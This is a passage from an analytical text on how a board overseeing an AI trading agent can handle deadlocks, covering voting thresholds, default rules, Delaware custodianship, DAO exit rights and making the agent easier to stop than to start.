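The model that interprets the resolution can also change without a vote. In November 2026, Releasebot carried OpenAI's notice that it planned to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT the following month. The October revision of the Model Spec also clarified how OpenAI's models should understand human intent and exercise judgment in unfamiliar situations. The next model might well classify a 3 percent fall as exceptional when the last one didn't, even though the minutes were the same. The board could keep a list of questions it has already answered and require any new model to give the same answers before it replaces the old one. Without such a rule, the operations manager could try the resolution on several models and install the one whose interpretation he or she prefers.

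## What the AI does when the group cannot decide

A group is deadlocked when no option can get the votes the rules require to change the default. An operations manager who installs the model with the most convenient reading can then keep it there until the board agrees on another. The agent keeps trading while the members argue, so they need to tell it beforehand what to do in a deadlock.

### Four ways to get stuck

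The trading board can't tie when all nine members vote, but if only eight vote, they can split four to four between a limit of 3 and a limit of 4. A tied motion normally fails, so whichever limit is already in force stays.

A board can also be stuck when one side clearly has a majority. If any change requires six votes, five of nine members can't lower the limit from 6 to 4 when the other four oppose it.

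One person with a veto can have the same effect. Suppose the company gives an investor who prefers a limit of 10 the right to refuse any change. A majority can still raise the limit from 2 to 4, because the investor also prefers 4 to 2. But if the limit is already between 4 and 10, the investor will block any cut and the majority won't vote for an increase, so the limit stays where it is.

The three blocs that disagree about falling markets have the opposite problem, since whichever instruction is in force, six members would vote to replace it. Requiring seven votes ends this cycle by keeping the current instruction in place. The agent will then stop trading, keep trading or sell everything, depending on which instruction was in force when the board adopted the new threshold.

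### The limits that no vote can change

A limit stays in force if too few members want to raise it and too few want to lower it. Suppose again that a change takes six votes. Six members prefer a limit of 3 or more, so the board can raise any limit below 3, but it can't raise a limit of 3 because only five prefer more than that. Six members prefer 6 or less, so the board can lower any limit above 6, but it can't lower a limit of 6 because only five prefer less. Any limit from 3 to 6 therefore stays in force once adopted.

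Suppose a board's *n* members are ordered by the limit they prefer, from lowest to highest. If a change takes *q* votes, and *q* is more than half of *n*, the board can't change a limit that lies between the ones preferred by the members in positions *n* − *q* + 1 and *q*, inclusive.

| Votes needed for a change | Limits the board can't change |
|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | Only 4 |
| 6 of 9 | 3 to 6 |
| 7 of 9 | 2 to 7 |
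| 8 of 9 | 1 to 8 |
| 9 of 9 | 0 to 10 |

The table assumes that everyone votes. Under an approval quorum, absences widen the range of limits the board can't change. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calculates that if a third of the members are away, a motion that needs a majority of all members must win three-quarters of those present. Suppose a change on the trading board takes five votes and the members who prefer 8 and 10 are traveling. Five of the other seven must then agree, and the board can't change a limit that is already anywhere from 2 to 4.

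A wide range also makes a bad bargain last longer. If the default is 0 and six votes are required, a chair who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can get a limit of just under 6. Letting any member make proposals afterwards would not help, because only five members would vote to lower the limit.

### Agents with divided overseers

The range matters most when someone other than the board can choose a point inside it. Suppose the six-vote board has set a limit of 4 for "normal markets". The operations manager decides that the markets aren't normal and enters 6. Five members want to return to 4, but that takes six votes. If the manager had entered 8, six members would have voted to cut it to 6. The manager, or an agent that interprets the resolution itself, can therefore go as high as 6 without the board overruling the choice.

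If the resolution had set a limit of 4 in all markets, the 6 would plainly disobey it and be invalid, and one member could insist on correcting it without a new vote. But when a resolution is vague, somebody has to rule on what it meant, and if that is the board's job, the ruling takes six votes.

Tsebelis and Garrett, in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* (2001), made the same calculation for the European Commission and the European Court of Justice. They placed seven governments on a line from 1, the least keen on European integration, to 7, the most keen. The Commission or the Court first decides how to apply a law, and the governments can then overrule it by passing a new one. If a new law needs unanimity, the governments can't overrule any decision from 1 to 7. If it needs five of the seven votes, roughly the EU's rule for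 qualified majorities, they can't overrule any decision from 3 to 5. If it needs a simple majority, only a decision at 4 is safe. An official who wants as much integration as possible would choose a point just short of 7 under unanimity and 5 under the five-vote rule.

Tsebelis and Garrett use this to explain which European institution led integration. Until 1987 any government could in practice veto new laws, and the Court drove integration by interpreting the treaties boldly. The Commission had similar freedom on paper but few new laws to apply. When majority voting spread, the Commission's freedom narrowed, but it had many more laws to work with and became the leading force. Divided principals therefore give an agent power only if it also has instructions it can stretch, and a trading agent collects more of these every year.

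The model assumes that governments can easily find out what their agents are doing and pass a new law. A board that gets its information from the operations manager can do neither easily, so its manager has more freedom to act than the table shows.

Political scientists had already studied American agencies in this way. Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott argued in 1996 that an agency gains freedom when several bodies must agree before anyone can correct it. John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan looked at congressional committees, which can protect an agency by keeping a bill from reaching a vote. Wikisum's *Shipan*, a set of student notes on one of Shipan's later models, outlines the arithmetic. Suppose the trading board decides by five votes, but only the chair, who prefers a limit of 6, can put a motion on the agenda. The manager enters a limit of 7.9. If the chair allows a motion, the members will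 amend it to 4, which is further from 6 than 7.9 is. The chair therefore does nothing and the limit stays at 7.9, although under simple majority rule only a limit of 4 should be safe.

In *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2013) looked for evidence of divided control by surveying 6,690 American federal administrators and program managers who influenced policy in their agencies. About a third replied. The more committees oversaw an agency, the less influence respondents said Congress had compared with the White House. At the time, 108 committees and subcommittees oversaw the Department of Homeland Security. The survey covered only a period when one party held Congress and the other the presidency. The results suggest that a president, who can take a single position, may gain more than agency officials do when Congress is divided among many committees. On the trading board,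 the chief executive could gain in the same way.

Terry Moe concluded almost the opposite about agencies. He argued that American agencies have less freedom than British ones because politicians who share power don't trust each other and write very detailed rules. Tsebelis replies that politicians can write such rules only when they agree on the details, and that their laws will otherwise be vague. Both arguments imply that a board should write precise instructions while its members still agree.

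### When an uncorrectable agent helps

The agent's freedom can be good for the group. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, start from the fact that a rule's effects can change as conditions do. If the members can't agree to update the rule, they may all prefer to let an agent do it.

Suppose the members care about how much money the agent puts at risk, and a limit of 4.5 carries as much risk in turbulent markets as a limit of 6 does in ordinary ones, and as little in calm markets as a limit of 3. The six-vote board can't change the limit in either case, so it stays at 4.5. Callander and Krehbiel measure a member's dissatisfaction by the square of the distance between the outcome and what he or she wants. If turbulent and calm markets are equally common, the member who prefers 3 and the member who prefers 6 each have a score of 9 half the time and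 0 the other half, an average of 4.5.

Now suppose the agent may adjust the limit and always keeps the risk at 5. The member who prefers 3 has a score of 4, and the one who prefers 6 has a score of 1. Six members are better off than with the fixed limit, which is just enough to approve the arrangement. Callander and Krehbiel conclude that an agent's freedom from interference can be a useful feature of the system. In their model, legislators can agree to delegate even when they can't agree on a rule, because the supermajority requirement protects the agent's adjustments from being reversed.

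The argument depends on what the agent is aiming for. If the agent kept the risk at 6, only four members would be better off. The argument also assumes that members know the agent's aims when they delegate. That may be reasonable for an agency whose director has a long public record, but the aims of a new AI model are much harder to know. The board could reduce the danger by letting the agent adjust the limit only between 4 and 5.

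### Rules for the agent during a deadlock

The board can choose what happens in a deadlock, and the choice affects how likely a deadlock is. Suppose a change takes six votes, the last valid limit was $6 million, and someone moves to set it at $4 million. For each deadlock rule, the table shows what the agent would do if the motion failed and how many members would vote for the motion. Each member is assumed to dislike a limit in proportion to its distance from the one they prefer.

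| What the agent does | Limit during the deadlock | Votes for a limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops trading | 0 | 6 |
| Keeps the last valid instruction | 6 | 5 |
| Does only what every member accepts | 0 | 6 |
| Acts as caretaker with a quarter of the old limit | 1.5 | 6 |
| Follows one member's ballot, drawn at random | Any of the nine figures | 7 |
| Follows the chair, who prefers 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Follows an outsider, whom members expect to choose 5 | 5 | 5 |

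If the AI keeps following the last instruction, its behavior is predictable, but the members who like that instruction benefit, as they do when a quorum is lost. Here four members prefer 6 or more, exactly enough to block a change, and they lose nothing by refusing to compromise.

Stopping the agent when the group cannot decide favors the two members who prefer limits of 0 and 1. They can't block a motion by themselves, and the other members have a strong reason to agree on a limit. But if two more members came to want the agent switched off, the four could keep it off by voting against every limit. Like any bad default, stopping also strengthens a chair who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers.

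"Stop" also needs a definition. An agent that has bought $3 million of shares may be about to make a second trade that protects the company if their price falls. Stopping between the two trades leaves the company with more risk than making both or neither.

Doing only what every member accepts works well if the disagreement is about one part of the agent's job. If the members disagree about foreign shares, the agent can go on trading domestic ones. But if they disagree about a single number, such as a trading limit, the rule lets a member who prefers 0 block all trading. The board could count factions instead of members, so that the five who support 4 and the four who support 6 both accept trading up to 4, but then whoever decides what counts as a faction would decide the limit.

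A caretaker keeps essential work going and avoids new commitments. The trading agent might complete half-finished trades, pay for what it has bought and trade up to a quarter of the old limit. This does less harm than a complete stop and still leaves most members wanting an agreement. But caretakers tend to acquire new duties. Belgium went 541 days without a newly formed government in 2010 and 2011, and its caretaker ministers sent fighter jets to Libya with parliament's approval. An AI caretaker would need a narrow written list of permitted actions and an expiry date.

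The random ballot does best in the table. Only the members who prefer 8 and 10 would choose a random draw over a limit of 4, so few members have a reason to cause a deadlock. The prospect of a draw may be enough to keep the board from ever needing one. If the board does hold a draw, the agent could end up with a limit of 10, so the board should probably exclude such extremes in advance.

Letting the chair decide is quick, which matters when the agent is waiting. But the chair gains power from every deadlock and usually controls the agenda, so he or she has a reason and the means to cause one. The board could reduce the temptation by drawing lots for the casting vote after a deadlock occurs.

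An outsider brought in to settle a deadlock has less to gain from the outcome than the members do, but the members will try to influence the decision. If they expect the outsider to split the difference, each side will exaggerate its demands. Baseball's salary arbitration avoids this by making the arbitrators choose either the player's figure or the club's, which gives both sides a reason to make moderate offers. The board might let its AI agent act as the outsider, but then whoever trains or instructs the agent would have the casting vote.

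### Budgets that continue

Governments face the same choice between stopping and continuing when they can't agree on a budget. The US federal government closed many of its offices for 43 days in October and November 2025 because Congress had not approved their funding. Essential employees, such as air traffic controllers, had to work without pay. The shutdown put pressure on both parties but also on people who had no vote in the dispute.

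Other countries let the old budget continue if nobody passes a new one. Tsebelis notes that last year's spending is then the default that every proposal has to beat. Spain has such a rule, and its government used the 2023 budget through 2024 and 2025. Salaries were still paid without anyone having to compromise. The old amounts also become less suitable as prices and needs change, as an agent's trading limit would if the market doubled.

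### Custodians and buyouts

Any stockholder in a deadlocked Delaware company can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, an outsider who takes over from the board. Under section 226 of the state's corporation law (Justia, *2021 Delaware Code*, 2021), the court may do so if the stockholders are too divided to elect new directors, or if a division among the directors is causing or threatening irreparable injury to the business.

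According to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226*, the custodian must continue the business rather than sell it off, unless the court orders otherwise. For small, closely held companies, the court can instead appoint a provisional director, who joins the board and can break a tie without replacing anyone.

A court may still be able to act when some shareholders refuse to take part. FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election* describes a family company in which two of four siblings refused to attend the 1999 stockholders' meeting. The other two asked for a custodian, and the court held that it could appoint one.

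Still, the court is reluctant to appoint a custodian. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Custodians* (2022) explains that the person asking generally has to show that the deadlock has lasted a significant time and that nothing less drastic will cure it. TransPerfect, a translation company, had two feuding founders, Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting. In December 2014 the court refused to appoint a temporary custodian for the company, although its two-person board and its stockholders were both deadlocked (Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company*, 2014).

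The following August, after a six-day trial, the Delaware Court of Chancery found the two sides hopelessly deadlocked. It considered three alternatives and then appointed a custodian to sell the company, although TransPerfect was solvent and, according to Delaware Business Court Insider's *Chancery Orders Sale of Solvent Company to Resolve Board Deadlock* (2015), quite profitable. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2017. Shawe then bought Elting's half, which left him in charge of the company.

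More than eight months passed between the refusal and the court's order to sell. An agent that places a thousand orders a day would have placed more than 150,000 in that time. Courts are therefore too slow to replace a rule for what the agent does during a deadlock.

An AI agent would also have to recognize the custodian's authority. If the company's broker accepts only instructions signed by six of the nine members, a court-appointed custodian can't change the limit, and the four members who caused the deadlock can go on blocking the change. The company could prepare for this by having the broker accept a separate key issued only on a court order.

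Owners can keep a deadlock out of court by agreeing on a buyout method in advance. In a "shotgun" clause, one owner names a price per share and the other must either buy or sell at that price. The person who names the price has a reason to be fair, like someone who cuts a cake and lets another person choose first. But if one owner knows that the other can't raise the money to buy, he or she can name a low price and be sure of getting the shares. The richer owner then has a reason to cause a deadlock.

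A buyout settles who instructs the AI by removing one of the principals. This works for two business partners but not for an electorate, and states that share an AI project might not accept a buyout at any price.

### Leaving with a share of the money

Some DAOs let dissenters leave instead of blocking a decision. Moloch, a DAO that began making grants to Ethereum projects in 2019, has a waiting period after each vote. Before the proposal takes effect, members who didn't vote for it can withdraw their share of the treasury, which they call a "ragequit".

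Suppose the nine board members have each put 10 million dollars into a common fund, and six of them vote to spend 27 million on a new trading system. If everyone stays, the system costs each member 3 million. If the three opponents use their right to withdraw and take out their 30 million, it costs each remaining member 4.5 million. The majority can still go ahead, but it has a reason to consider the opponents' views. A minority can't keep the old arrangement in force by refusing to agree, so members gain little from deadlock.

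A trained model is harder to divide than money. Departing members could each take a copy, which would give every faction an AI that follows its wishes. This might be a sensible settlement for an ordinary trading agent, but for a dangerous model it would defeat the purpose of keeping the weights under shared keys.

Lido lets people earn income from their ether by helping to run the Ethereum network. Holders of its LDO token govern it, but the ether belongs to its users, who hold a different token called stETH. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* explains that LDO holders might approve something that harms the users. In mid-2025 the LDO holders voted to let users delay decisions and, if enough users object, block those decisions until the objectors have left.

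1. **Normal.** An approved proposal waits three days before anyone can carry it out.
2. **Delay.** If users lock up stETH worth at least 1 percent of all the ether in Lido, the wait rises to five days. It grows with the amount locked, up to 45 days. The DAO can still approve proposals but can't carry them out.
3. **Exit.** At 10 percent, Lido blocks all proposals until the objectors have withdrawn their ether or, according to The Block, the DAO has dropped the measure.

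*Dual Governance*, an analysis of the design, describes leaving room for the two sides to negotiate as one of the design's aims. If the delay grows linearly, users with 5.5 percent would get about 25 days for talks. People who object must lock up their tokens and can't use them in the meantime. After an exit, users who had already requested a withdrawal and locked up their claim to the money must wait another 60 to 180 days for it, according to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*. These restrictions discourage frivolous objections, but also objections from users who need their money soon.

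A similar rule could protect the trading company's customers, who have no seats on its board. Customers with 1 percent of the money could delay an increase in the agent's limit, and those with 10 percent could postpone it until they had withdrawn their money. The board would still pass the test for control, because a majority could change what the agent does once the objectors had left. But a rival with enough money could become a customer and use the rule to delay an urgent correction, so cuts in the limit should take effect at once.

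### Easy to stop, hard to start

The board could also build this difference between cuts and rises into its voting rules. As with the signing keys, the main reason is that a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken start. Making it easier to stop also gives a manager less reason to stretch the rules. If raising and lowering the limit both take six votes, a manager can keep it at 6. If raising it takes seven votes and lowering it takes five, the safe range is 2 to 4, and a majority can undo anything higher.

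| Votes to raise the limit | Votes to lower it | Limits that stay in force |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 2 to 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | None |

The last row shows how the idea can go wrong. If five members can raise the limit and two can lower it, five will raise it to 4 and the two most cautious will cut it to 1, again and again. To prevent this, the two thresholds must add up to more than nine. Otherwise, two groups with no member in common can keep undoing each other's changes. A rule that lets two members make a lasting cut therefore requires eight votes for a rise, and the limit ends up at 1, the second most cautious member's preferred figure.

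Making the agent easier to stop also reduces what a majority can do. If raising the trading limit takes seven votes, a majority of five can't raise it from 2 to 4, so the board passes the test for control when it wants less trading but not when it wants more. A minority that can stop the agent can also demand something in return for agreeing to restart it, such as a seat on a committee.

These objections are weaker if the stop is temporary. If two members cut the limit to zero, the cut could last five trading days instead of until the next meeting, and five members could restart the agent sooner. If each member could join only one halt a quarter, the two most cautious members could stop the agent for at most five of about 62 trading days. A lasting cut would still need five votes. During the halt, the agent would finish or reverse half-completed trades under a plan the board had approved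 beforehand.

The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion when people depend on the AI's work. If an agent orders a hospital's supplies, for example, the board could let two members limit it to basic service for a few days but require seven votes to switch it off.
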